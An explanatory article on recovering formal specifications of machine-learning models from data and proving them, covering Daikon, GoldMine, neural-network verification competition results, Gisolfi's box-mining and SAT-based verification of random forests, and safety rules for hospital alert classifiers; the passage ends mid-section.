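# Discovering formal specifications from data to check whether a model can be trusted

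## What a formal specification of a model is, and why people try to find one in data

A formal specification is a statement, in logic or mathematics, of what a program or machine-learning model must do. Because the statement is exact, a computer can try to prove that the system satisfies it for every input in some range, whereas a test checks only one input at a time.

But a proof needs a statement to prove, and nobody has written one for most trained models, so researchers have tried to recover specifications from data. An algorithm called the miner searches records of behaviour for regularities and proposes them as rules. A second program then tries to prove that the model follows them. Whether the result is grounds to trust the model depends on where the rules came from and who has reviewed them since.

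### The parts of a specification

Take a model f that turns an input x, which is a list of numbers such as sensor readings, into an output f(x). The usual specification has the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P is a condition on the input, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the output. For every input x that meets P, the model's output f(x) must meet Q. The specification requires nothing for other inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give this as the standard problem for neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple numerical units. A single counterexample, meaning an input for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false, is enough to refute the specification.

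Very often P is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input: l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁, l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂ and so on. With two inputs a box is a rectangle, and with more it is an axis-aligned hyperrectangle. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, provides an example. Its networks take five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and choose one of five advisories to help the aircraft avoid a collision. Under one of its rules, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Written for a verifier, the rule is five intervals, one per measurement, and a constraint on the output. A box limits each input separately, so it cannot express a condition like "the first reading exceeds the second".

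Verification means proving or refuting that a model meets a given specification for every input in a stated scope. For example, a proof for pressures from 0 to 12 bar doesn't show whether the model meets the specification at 13 bar. Validation means judging whether the specification expresses what people want. A verifier can't judge this because it only compares the model with the specification and has no access to people's intentions.

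Proofs and statistical tests give different guarantees. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the scope and the model passes on all of them. If the model failed on a fraction p of inputs, it would pass the whole test with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. Passing therefore gives a statistical bound of about three failures per 10,000 inputs, with 95% confidence, provided that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A proof certificate is a checkable result from a verifier showing that no counterexample exists anywhere in the scope, however rare.

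### Ten records of a valve

In an invented example, a plant has ten records of a relief valve. The valve was shut at 2.0, 3.5, 4.8, 5.9, 6.6 and 7.4 bar, and open at 8.6, 9.3, 10.1 and 11.5 bar. A simple miner separates the two groups at the midpoint between 7.4 and 8.6 and outputs "pressure above 8 implies open". This is a mined specification because an algorithm produced it from data. It is still a candidate because nobody has proved that any model satisfies it, and nobody has accepted it as right.

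The plant has trained a model to operate the valve. The model computes 5p − 42 from the pressure p and opens the valve when the result is positive. The verifier searches for a violation of the rule, which would be a pressure above 8 and up to 12 (the top of the gauge) for which 5p − 42 is zero or less. At p = 8.2, the model computes 41 − 42 = −1 and keeps the valve shut. The verifier returns 8.2 as a counterexample, which refutes the candidate rule.

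Either the model or the rule could be wrong. The vessel may be unsafe above 8 bar, in which case the model has a dangerous fault that ten records would never have revealed. Or the vessel may be rated to 8.4 bar, in which case the model is fine and the figure of 8 is an accident of the gap between 7.4 and 8.6, where the plant has no records. A threshold of 8.4 fits the data exactly as well as one of 8. The verifier can't distinguish the two cases, because it receives the same model and the same rule in both. Deciding between them requires outside information, such as the vessel's pressure rating or an engineer's knowledge of why the valve is there.

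A rule can be inadequate even when the verifier proves it. Suppose the candidate is instead "pressure above 8.5 implies open". Over the range from 8.5 to 12, 5p − 42 is always at least 0.5, so the valve always opens and the verifier proves the rule. But if the vessel bursts at 8 bar, the rule doesn't require the valve to open in time.

### Why hand-written specifications are scarce

People look for specifications in data partly because they are hard to write by hand, even when no machine learning is involved. In 2002, *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus) called the need to describe correct behaviour formally a major barrier to program verification, since programmers had always been reluctant to do it. *Static Specification Inference Using Predicate Mining* (Ramanathan, Grama and Jagannathan) adds that the specifications of complex software are often missing, imprecise or too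 complex to encode. Chip designers do write such rules, which they call assertions, but according to *GoldMine* (Sheridan, Liu and Vasudevan), producing a small set that covers a design well can take several rounds of revision and months of work.

Trained models are especially hard to specify because people tend to use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but can't write down a complete rule for getting from one to the other. They may still know parts of the rule. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software, for example, formulated nine such partial rules, but they were working with five inputs that had physical meanings. An image classifier's input is a few thousand pixel values, and nobody can state in terms of pixels when a picture contains a pedestrian.

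Cordeiro and colleagues describe another problem with the precondition. It should cover only the inputs a model receives in operation, which are a small part of the input space, because there is no reason to require anything of the model elsewhere. But that part usually has no precise mathematical definition. People commonly use small neighbourhoods around known data points instead, and require the output to stay stable inside each one. Such specifications are easy to produce in bulk, but they require stability even around points where the model's answer is questionable.

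The field still relies on a few hand-written rules. For example, four of the thirty benchmarks in its 2026 competition reuse ACAS Xu networks, nine years after the original paper.

A miner can get more information from four sources. The first is labelled data, which pairs past inputs with the right answers, supplied by a person or a later event. Errors in the labels pass into the rules. The second is a reference algorithm, an older, hand-designed method whose behaviour people already accept as a guide to correct behaviour, though the rules then inherit its mistakes. The third is the trained model itself, for instance the pattern of activity among its neurons when it gives a certain answer. The fourth is traces, which are records of a system's states or actions over time. The miner looks in them for regularities of order and delay, which researchers usually write in temporal logic, a notation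 for statements about time.

These sources differ in how independent they are of the model being checked. Rules that come from the model itself describe what it does, so proving one confirms that the description is accurate, but someone must still judge whether the behaviour is right. Rules from labels or from an older algorithm can contradict the model. A contradiction is informative even when, as with the valve, it does not show whether the model or the rule is wrong.

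### Origins in software and chip design

Mining rules from behaviour predates the current interest in neural networks. The best-known early tool for it is Daikon, which detects likely invariants. An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a certain point in a program. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) lists typical forms, such as a variable being constant, never being zero, staying within a range, or being a linear function of another variable.

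Daikon treats these forms as templates. A programmer runs the program on a set of tests, and Daikon records the values of the variables and uses them to fill in the templates. It then checks each resulting property against the recorded values and discards it if any value violates it. If x takes the values 3, 7 and 12, Daikon discards "x = 3" at the second value but keeps "x ≠ 0" and "3 ≤ x ≤ 12". *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* explains that Daikon reports a remaining property only if it is statistically justified, does not link unrelated variables and does not follow from other properties in the report.

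Daikon's invariants are only "likely" because its output depends on how thorough the tests were. The range from 3 to 12 may hold for the program in general or only for the tests that were run. In *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) ran Daikon on textbook programs whose invariants were already known, and it recovered them. They claim that it is accurate, at least for small programs.

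Ammons and colleagues looked for rules about the order of a program's steps, whereas Daikon looked at values. Their tool monitors a program as it runs and condenses the frequent patterns of interaction into state machines, which are diagrams of which step may follow which. The project's page, *Specification Mining*, gives the maxim "Common behavior is correct behavior." This assumes that a working program has been debugged enough to carry strong hints of the correct protocol. Rare departures from the common pattern are then treated as possible bugs, and the tool found serious ones this way. An expert still examines and refines the state machines before any verifier uses them. The maxim applies poorly to a newly trained model, because no one has debugged it in the ordinary sense and its common behaviour is what needs checking.

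A later tool, Bach, comes closer to the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Smith, Ferns and Albarghouthi (2017), in *Discovering Relational Specifications*, designed it to work from tables of inputs and outputs, without the code. Bach normally eliminates a candidate rule if there is any negative evidence, meaning a combination of records that contradicts the rule. It also requires positive evidence, meaning records in which the rule applies and holds, because an empty table contradicts no rule.

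When a candidate is too strong, Bach tries to fix it by adding a precondition. One example is the candidate abs(x) = x, where abs returns the absolute value of a number. The records for 1 and 2 support it, and those for −10 and −3 contradict it. Bach sorts the inputs into those two groups and searches for a condition that separates them. It finds x ≥ 0, so the repaired rule is x ≥ 0 ⇒ abs(x) = x, which happens to be true. Finding a precondition is therefore a classification problem, for which machine learning has many methods.

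GoldMine added the step that Daikon and Bach lack, an attempt at proof. Sheridan and colleagues built it for hardware designs, and it runs in a loop:

1. It simulates the design, typically for 10,000 clock cycles on random inputs, and records the signals.
2. For each output it discards the inputs that cannot influence that output, so that a chance correlation with an unrelated signal cannot produce a rule.
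3. It grows a decision tree, which splits the records again and again on the value of one input signal. Where all the records in a branch agree on the output, the path to that branch becomes a candidate such as "if a = 1 and b = 1 then c = 1".
4. A formal verifier tries to prove each candidate of the design, for all inputs.
5. If the proof fails, the counterexample joins the data. It contradicts the old rule, so the tree must split further, and the next candidate is narrower.

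On Rigel, a processor design with more than 1,000 cores, the mining step took about 45 minutes for 121 outputs, 700 inputs and 20,000 samples, and one of the verifiers needed about 30 minutes per 2,000 candidates. The choice of data made a large difference. When the team mined recordings of the processor's ordinary test programs, very few candidates survived proof. Random inputs raised the share sharply, and for one module every candidate turned out to be true. Normal operation had exercised too little of the design. (A designer can simulate a chip on random inputs at will. A hospital cannot do the same with its patients.)

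The valve problem also arose with GoldMine. When a candidate fails, a person has to decide whether the miner proposed a spurious rule or the design has a bug that violates a genuine one. When a candidate passes, the proof shows only that the design always behaves that way, and the behaviour may be a bug that the designer never intended.

### What neural network verifiers can handle now

The best public measure is the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams and 3,618 checks over 553 networks. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

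The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes lower and upper limits on the network's output over the whole input region at once. If the worst limit satisfies the postcondition, the proof is complete. If not, the tool splits the problem into cases, computes tighter limits for each and continues until it has covered every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. Its results on six of the benchmarks show which checks are difficult.

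| Benchmark in Ladner and colleagues | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
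| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count (the number of values set in training) is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 checks on the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those checks let only a single pixel vary. A vision transformer two thousand times smaller had already been simplified by its proposers, but α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of its checks unsettled because the transformer's internal operations are harder to bound. None of the benchmark networks is a large language model. In safeNLP, a language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, but the checks cover only the tiny classifier that takes those numbers as input.

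Verification seems to work well for small models with a few numerical inputs, the kind that box rules suit best. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of about two minutes per check, whereas the original work took anywhere from seconds to days and left some checks unfinished. For these models, a lack of good specifications now seems to limit verification more than a lack of proving power.

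The properties also vary widely. Many benchmarks require stability around a data point. The aircraft-parts benchmark also contains monotonicity rules, which require the output to move in a given direction as an input changes, and if-then rules, which require the estimate to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. Other benchmarks concern the stability of a controller or the physical limits of a power grid. Until recently, the standard input language could not describe a property of two networks together or of a network's hidden neurons. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a successor that can describe both, and the tools in the competition handled most of the benchmarks in the new format.

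Some limits affect what a verdict means more than how quickly a verifier reaches it. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or vanish when the software changes. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers to the same question and both be counted correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the output is checked by running the network in one fixed environment. This makes the ruling reproducible, but it still depends on that environment.

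Anyone can confirm a counterexample by feeding it to the model, but the competition still accepts the verdict "holds" without a checkable proof, and tools have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its makers built in two months largely with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. On the vision transformer, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those results may be right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples beforehand and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. A separate program could check such results if tools produced proof certificates, which Ladner and colleagues list as a longer-term requirement.

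## Two-variable range rules mined from data and proved of a random forest

Box rules suit tree ensembles even better than they suit small neural networks, because each tree already divides the inputs into boxes. A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each branch and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. Each leaf therefore covers a box of inputs. A random forest contains many such trees, trained on random variations of the same data, and outputs the class with the most votes.

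Gisolfi's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses this structure to mine rules and then prove them. One algorithm searches labelled records for a box in two of the inputs where one class dominates, which gives a candidate rule of the form "if a ≤ x₁ ≤ b and c ≤ x₂ ≤ d, then the model predicts red". A second program tries to prove that a trained forest obeys the rule. The first algorithm uses only the records, so the forest may violate the rules that the algorithm finds.

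Limiting rules to two inputs lets a person draw a two-variable rule as a rectangle, though experiments would have to test whether people understand such rules. The limit also reduces the computation needed for the search.

### Finding the best box

Suppose a plant has seven records of a pump, each with a pressure, a temperature and an outcome, which is +1 for a failure and −1 for normal running.

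| Temperature | 1 bar | 2 bar | 3 bar | 4 bar | 5 bar | 6 bar | 7 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | | +1 | | −1 | | +1 | −1 |
| 30 °C | −1 | | +1 | | +1 | | |
| Both rows added | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The score of a box is the sum of the numbers inside it, so a high score means many failures and few normal records. Finding the best box is a version of the maximal subarray problem, which Ulf Grenander posed for detecting patterns in images (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016, *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles*). In one dimension, the problem is to find the unbroken run of numbers with the largest sum, which Jay Kadane's method does in one pass.

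Kadane's algorithm reads the row from left to right, keeping a running sum and the best sum so far. In the bottom row of the table, the −1 at 1 bar makes the running sum negative. The algorithm discards that sum and starts again at 2 bar, because a negative start would lower the total of whatever follows. The running sum is then 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2. The best sum is 3, for the range from 2 to 6 bar. This range includes the normal record at 4 bar because the two failures after it add more than it subtracts.

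Jon Bentley extended the method to two dimensions. For every choice of first and last row, his algorithm adds up the rows from first to last, column by column, and runs Kadane's algorithm on the result. In the pump data, the best score is 1 for the 20 °C row alone, 2 for the 30 °C row alone, and 3 for both together. The highest-scoring box therefore gives the candidate rule "if the pressure is from 2 to 6 bar and the temperature from 20 to 30 °C, predict failure". On a grid with n rows and n columns, Bentley's method takes on the order of n³ steps, compared with n⁴ for testing every pair of opposite corners.

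Most of the grid is usually empty, though. If 1,000 records all have different pressures and temperatures, the grid has a million cells and only 1,000 of them contain anything. Gisolfi's Sparse Sub-Rectangle algorithm (SSR) takes advantage of this. It keeps Bentley's loop over first and last rows but replaces Kadane's algorithm with a search tree (a data structure, unrelated to the trees in the forest). The leaves of the search tree are the columns of the grid. Each node above them covers a stretch of columns and stores four sums:

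- S, the total of the stretch
- L, the best run that starts at its left edge
- R, the best run that ends at its right edge
- X, the best run anywhere in it

A parent node can compute its own sums from those of its left child (₁) and right child (₂):

S = S₁ + S₂
L = max(L₁, S₁ + L₂)
R = max(R₂, S₂ + R₁)
X = max(X₁, X₂, R₁ + L₂)

In the pump example, let the left child cover 1 to 4 bar (−1, +1, +1, −1) and the right child 5 to 7 bar (+1, +1, −1). The best run inside each child sums to 2. The left child has R₁ = 1, from the run 2 to 4 bar, and the right child has L₂ = 2, from the run 5 to 6 bar. Joining these runs gives 1 + 2 = 3, the same answer as Kadane's algorithm.

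When SSR adds a record, it updates only the nodes above that record's column, about log₂ m of them for m columns. It skips empty cells, because a zero cannot change the best sum. With n records there are at most n starting rows, and SSR inserts at most n records from each, so it takes on the order of n² log₂ m steps. SSR loses its speed advantage on a grid with few empty cells, and Gisolfi gives its worst-case running time as the same as that of Bentley's method.

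Computational geometers had already reached about the same speed. Backurs and colleagues trace an n² log n method for weights of +1 and −1 to the 1990s. *Adaptive Techniques to find Optimal Planar Boxes* (Barbay, Navarro and Pérez-Lantero, 2012) describes a tree from 2009 that stores the same four quantities at each node. A later method removed the log n factor. An algorithm substantially faster than n² looks unlikely, because Backurs and colleagues showed that it would also give a breakthrough on the long-studied problem of finding the heaviest group of mutually connected nodes in a network.

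The running time rises steeply with the number of inputs in the rule. With n records, the fastest known method for finding a box in d inputs takes on the order of nᵈ steps. For 10,000 records, this is a hundred million steps with two inputs and a trillion with three. Searching the model instead of the records doesn't avoid the problem. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) studied the largest box in which a simple local explanation of a model gives the same predictions as the model. They proved that even approximating this box can take a number of model evaluations that grows with the binomial coefficient "D choose D/2" for D inputs, which is about 155 million for 30 inputs.

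Users of SSR can set a minimum support (the number of records in a box) and a minimum purity (the share of those records that belong to the predicted class). The pump box has a support of 5 and a purity of 80%. If the plant required 100% purity, the largest boxes would contain only two records each. Users can also group neighbouring values into bins, which makes the search faster but the edges of the box coarser. SSR breaks ties at random, so it can miss the best box, but Gisolfi only needed to find interesting structure.

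He timed SSR on 202 learning tasks from 95 public data sets. It finished within 100 seconds on data sets with roughly 100,000 records and on those with roughly 1,000 inputs. The number of inputs affected the time more than the number of records did, because SSR searches every pair of inputs separately, which means 171 searches for 19 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000. SSR presumably needed coarse bins to reach these times on the largest data sets, since an unbinned search over 100,000 records could need billions of insertions per pair.

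Searching half a million pairs will also turn up some boxes that look pure by luck, particularly if the minimum support is low. Proving later that the forest obeys such a rule doesn't correct for this, because a forest trained on the same records may have learned the same chance pattern.

### Turning a forest into Boolean logic

Gisolfi's verifier, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA), translates the forest and the rule into a formula with true-or-false variables. It then passes the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. TEA writes the formula so that any such values describe a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the rule is proved.

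Suppose the plant has trained a forest of three very small trees:

- Tree 1 votes "normal" if the pressure is at most 3.5 bar, and otherwise "failure".
- Tree 2 votes "failure" if the pressure is at most 4.5 bar, and otherwise "normal".
- Tree 3 votes "failure" if the temperature is at most 35 °C, and otherwise "normal".

TEA creates one variable for each threshold. Let A stand for "pressure at most 3.5", B for "pressure at most 4.5" and C for "temperature at most 35". The formula then has these parts:

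1. In each tree the root is always active. A left child is active exactly when its parent is active and the parent's threshold variable is true, and a right child when the parent is active and the variable is false.
2. An active leaf casts its tree's vote. If N₁, N₂ and N₃ mean that trees 1, 2 and 3 vote "normal", then N₁ is the same as A, N₂ is the same as not-B, and N₃ is the same as not-C.
3. Thresholds on the same input must be in order, so A implies B. Without this constraint the solver could choose a pressure that is both below 3.5 and above 4.5.
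4. A counter adds up the votes. Let S(j, m) mean that at least j of the first m trees vote "normal". This is true if S(j, m−1) is already true, or if tree m votes "normal" and S(j−1, m−1) is true. "Normal" wins the vote exactly when S(2, 3) is true.
5. The edges of the box become new threshold variables, which TEA fixes so that the pressure lies between 2 and 6 and the temperature between 20 and 30. They join the ordering too, so "temperature at most 30" implies C.
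6. Finally, TEA asserts that some class other than the one in the rule wins. Here this means that S(2, 3) is true.

The solver looks for a setting that satisfies all six parts. The temperature is at most 30, so C is true and tree 3 does not vote "normal". The two "normal" votes must therefore come from trees 1 and 2, which requires A to be true and B to be false. But A implies B, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves the rule for every pressure and temperature in the box, including values nobody has recorded.

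One of the plant's records, at 4 bar and 20 °C, lies in the box but shows a pump running normally. The proof guarantees that the forest predicts "failure" there, so the forest must get this record wrong. Because SSR accepted a purity of 80%, the rule can cover such records, and the verifier receives only the rule.

The example also shows why TEA has to count votes. Tree 1 breaks the rule at 3 bar and tree 2 breaks it at 5 bar, but the other two trees outvote them each time. *Silas* (2019) describes a tool that checks a specification on each tree separately, so many checks can run in parallel. If every tree passes, so does the forest. The paper acknowledges that this method is incomplete, because it cannot prove a specification that is true of the forest but violated by even one tree. TEA's counter avoids this problem but needs extra variables for each class, and their number grows with the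 square of the number of trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) also puts a forest's majority vote into a SAT formula, using an inequality on the number of votes.

Another way to check a forest is to go through its boxes one by one, as VoTE does (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, 2019). A forest of T trees of depth d has up to 2^(d·T) combinations of leaves, but most are impossible for the same reason that A without B is impossible. VoTE skips the impossible ones and tests the rest. A SAT solver instead turns each dead end into a new constraint, which can rule out many other combinations at once.

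Gisolfi compared VoTE and TEA on 3,000 checks of whether a forest's prediction stays stable near a test point, using simulated vehicle collisions. VoTE was faster with 20 trees of depth 20, taking 367 seconds to TEA's 965, but slower with 25 trees, taking 2,520 seconds to TEA's 1,950. He took VoTE's times from its own publication and trained his own forests, so the comparison is approximate. The difference was clearer on images of handwritten digits, where VoTE's checks had covered only changes within windows of 5 by 5 pixels, whereas TEA's could cover changes to all 784 pixels together.

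TEA's encoding works only for ensembles that vote. Gradient-boosted trees instead add up a real number from each tree, so verifying them requires a solver that can also do arithmetic (an SMT solver). *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies one to a model of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, with 100 trees and four inputs. The paper also warns that the software stores the model's starting score separately from its trees, so a program that copies only the trees would verify a different model. The solver's answer would not reveal the mistake. A SAT solver can write out a proof of "unsatisfiable" for another program to check, but that check cannot show that the formula describes the deployed model.

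### When a rule has exceptions

Gisolfi illustrates the whole method on synthetic data with two inputs and two classes, red and blue. SSR found one mostly red box and one mostly blue box, which he then tested as candidate rules on two random forests. TEA proved that one forest follows both rules and found counterexamples for the other. The boxes describe the data, so even a forest that is accurate overall may not follow them.

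He expects the second outcome to be the usual one, because a simple two-variable rule for a model of realistic size will very probably fail somewhere in its box. The boundaries of a forest's trees cross to create many tiny boxes, some with an unusual majority vote. If a forest has 19 inputs and the rule limits two of them, TEA must also prove the rule for every value of the other 17, including combinations that could never occur.

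His remedy is to list the exceptions. When the solver finds a counterexample, the threshold conditions it meets and fails define a box in which the forest behaves the same way. TEA can exclude that box and run the solver again, repeating until no counterexample remains. In the pump example, suppose tree 1 had its threshold at 4.9 bar instead of 3.5. Trees 1 and 2 would then both vote "normal" between 4.5 and 4.9 bar, and the original rule would fail. TEA could prove the corrected rule, "from 2 to 6 bar and from 20 to 30 °C, the forest predicts failure, except above 4.5 and up to 4.9 bar".

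The thesis includes one such rule for real data, the public Statlog image classification set, which has 19 numerical inputs. SSR found a box over two of the inputs for one class, and TEA verified that the forest predicts that class throughout the box, with two listed exceptions.

Gisolfi reports that the exceptions are often few or contain no data. He argues that if they contain no data, the two ranges alone can serve as a simple, verified rule for the model's behaviour. This argument has some merit, because the forest had no examples to learn from in those regions. Its outputs there depend on where the thresholds happened to fall, and inputs may rarely land there in use. Two ranges are also easier to remember without a list of exceptions.

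However, the shortened rule is false for some inputs in the box, and the reason for seeking a proof was to cover every input. We can only claim that exceptions will rarely matter, and that claim needs statistical evidence. If none of 1,000 fresh records falls in the excepted regions, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of inputs do. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, that could be up to 3,000 decisions. The training records are weaker evidence, because training fitted the forest's thresholds to them.

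The argument is weaker still where somebody can choose the inputs. In another chapter, Gisolfi uses more than 100,000 test records to check six forests that screen vehicles for dangerous radioactive sources. He asks whether changing only the vehicle's characteristics, such as its size and payload, could change a forest's prediction, because a smuggler could pick a vehicle that evades detection. Three forests passed on every record, and the other three failed on fewer than one in 2,000. He treats even such rare failures as a reason to prefer the forests that passed. By the same reasoning, an auditor of a security system should want to see every exception, including those that contain no data.

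TEA lets the user handle unlikely inputs more openly by drawing a small box around each training record and restricting the proof to the union of those boxes, as Gisolfi does for his safety rules for hospital alerts. Inputs far from any record are then excluded from the start, and readers can see how far from the data the guarantee extends.

Adding exceptions also changes what the rule can show. The original box came from labelled records and could show that the forest was wrong. The exceptions come from the forest's own behaviour, so the corrected rule agrees with the forest by construction. This makes it useful as an accurate description of the forest, and the thesis mainly uses it that way, for interpretability. But if the forest is wrong inside an exception, the corrected rule includes the error as normal behaviour, and a person has to notice it.

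### Trees and networks on the collision-avoidance rules

Gisolfi used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance rules to compare TEA with Reluplex, the tool that first verified the ACAS Xu neural networks. People wrote these rules by hand, so the experiment tests only the part of his method that proves rules.

The original system was a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, which the networks compressed. The table is not public, so he generated a similar one with published code. He trained a single decision tree on it and ran Reluplex's published experiments on the same table and computers. He left out two rules because they concern a network's numerical scores, which a voting tree does not produce. Each check had a 12-hour limit.

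| Rule, in brief | Reluplex on neural networks | TEA on one decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: do not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved, 7,214 s | Proved, 8.6 s |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: do not advise "clear of conflict" | Refuted, 21,145 s | Proved, 81 s |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | Refuted, 2,809 s | Refuted, 9.0 s |
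| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: advise "clear of conflict" | No answer in 43,200 s | Refuted, 6.6 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | No answer in 43,200 s | Proved, 283 s |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted, 285 s | Refuted, 3.9 s |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": advise "strong left" | Refuted, 66 s | Refuted, 12 s |
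| 10. Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | Refuted, 18,442 s | Refuted, 7.3 s |

Where both tools finished, TEA was between 5 and about 2,500 times faster than Reluplex, but TEA was verifying single trees and Reluplex neural networks. A single tree contains only comparisons with thresholds and doesn't need TEA's vote counter, whereas each network had eight layers and 300 units whose outputs feed into one another. The times therefore support choosing a tree when it is accurate enough, as Gisolfi concludes. They don't show that TEA would be faster than Reluplex on the same model, and TEA cannot take a neural network as input.

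The result is also from 2022, when Reluplex was already an old tool. The 2026 competition showed that getting an answer for a network this small no longer typically takes hours.

The tree reproduced its training data with 100% accuracy but still broke five of the eight rules. Either the regenerated table breaks them too, or the tree breaks them on inputs between the table's entries. The tree was proved to satisfy rule 4, but a counterexample showed that the networks, which matched the training data 99.67% of the time, break it. Gisolfi attributes the difference to how closely each model fits the table.

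He also trained forests on the table, with trees up to 16 levels deep, to see how checking time grows. For most rules, it rose roughly in line with the number of trees. Rule 7 was the exception, and its unusual pattern persisted when he repeated the experiment. He suggests that for this rule the solver may have had more possible counterexamples to eliminate, or may have learned less useful constraints. SAT solvers have no good worst-case guarantee, so a user can't be sure in advance how long a new rule will take to check.

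## Safety rules for hospital alerts and the choice of an alarm threshold

If a model that raises alarms breaks a safety rule, its users can sometimes fix it without retraining by making it more sensitive. It then raises the alarm in more cases, including those where the rule requires it, but also raises more false alarms. Gisolfi tried this with forests that classify hospital alerts, and used TEA to find how sensitive a forest must be to satisfy a given rule.

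People wrote the rules in this experiment by hand, as they did for ACAS Xu. But the method would work equally well on rules mined from data, and a later project by the same group set out to derive rules this way.

### Nurse or doctor

Bedside monitors sound an alert when a seriously ill patient's vital signs become unstable. Someone then has to decide whether the nurse on duty can deal with the problem or a doctor is needed. Calling a doctor too late can be fatal, but calling one unnecessarily takes the doctor away from other patients. Gisolfi's forests make this decision using heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, the heart's electrical activity, and other measures of circulation calculated from these.

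The data came from intensive care units and step-down units, which closely monitor less ill patients, at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Clinicians rated the severity of each event from 1 to 4. Gisolfi grouped ratings of 1 and 2 as "low severity", which a nurse would handle, and ratings of 3 and 4 as "high severity", which call for a doctor. The training set had 837 samples.

In the group's experience, clinicians disagree about such ratings around 30% of the time. Usually, they discuss each case until they reach a consensus. Gisolfi instead wanted to know whether the disagreements were noise or came from systematically different ways of judging patients. He trained one forest on a doctor's labels and another on a nurse's, using the same events and inputs. Each forest had ten trees with up to ten levels, and every leaf contained at least ten training samples.

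The two forests detect about the same share of severe events over a range of false alarm rates (the share of low-severity events for which a forest calls a doctor). The nurse's forest detects more severe events when very few false alarms are acceptable, but it is less likely to call a doctor in less obvious cases. Gisolfi says this matches clinicians' observation that nurses handle as much as they can themselves but escalate extreme cases quickly.

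### Six rules for obvious emergencies

Gisolfi argues that clinicians expect a model to make mistakes in confusing cases, but would lose confidence in it if it missed an emergency that any of them would recognise. He gives six examples of rules against such mistakes. The forest must predict "high severity" if:

1. blood oxygen is at most 75%
2. heart rate is at most 20 beats per minute
3. heart rate is above 130 beats per minute
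4. breathing rate is above 30 breaths per minute
5. blood oxygen is at most 85% and breathing rate is above 30
6. diastolic blood pressure is above 100 and systolic blood pressure is above 150

Each precondition is a box that limits only one or two inputs. The thesis presents these as possible safety rules and doesn't claim that any hospital has adopted them.

A misprint in the thesis shows how easily a formal rule can go wrong. The table of rules gives rule 3 as heart rate "≤ 130", but the figure and the discussion both have "above 130". The printed version would trigger a call to a doctor for almost every healthy person at rest, which a reader would notice only if they knew what a normal heart rate is. It would also make rule 2 redundant, since a heart rate of at most 20 is also at most 130.

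Rule 5 is redundant because any patient who meets its precondition also meets that of rule 4, so a forest that obeys rule 4 must obey rule 5. However, a forest can obey rule 5 and still violate rule 4.

### How the threshold changes the forest's answer

In these forests, a leaf votes "high severity" if the share of severe events among its training samples is at least the threshold T, and "low severity" otherwise. A leaf with 8 severe events out of 20 has a share of 0.4, so it votes "low severity" at T = 0.5 and "high severity" at T = 0.3.

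Suppose a forest has three trees, and a patient's measurements lead to leaves with shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The forest raises the alarm if at least two trees vote for it, which happens when T is 0.4 or lower. The highest threshold at which this patient still triggers an alarm is therefore 0.4. We call this the patient's alarm level, a(x), where x is the list of measurements.

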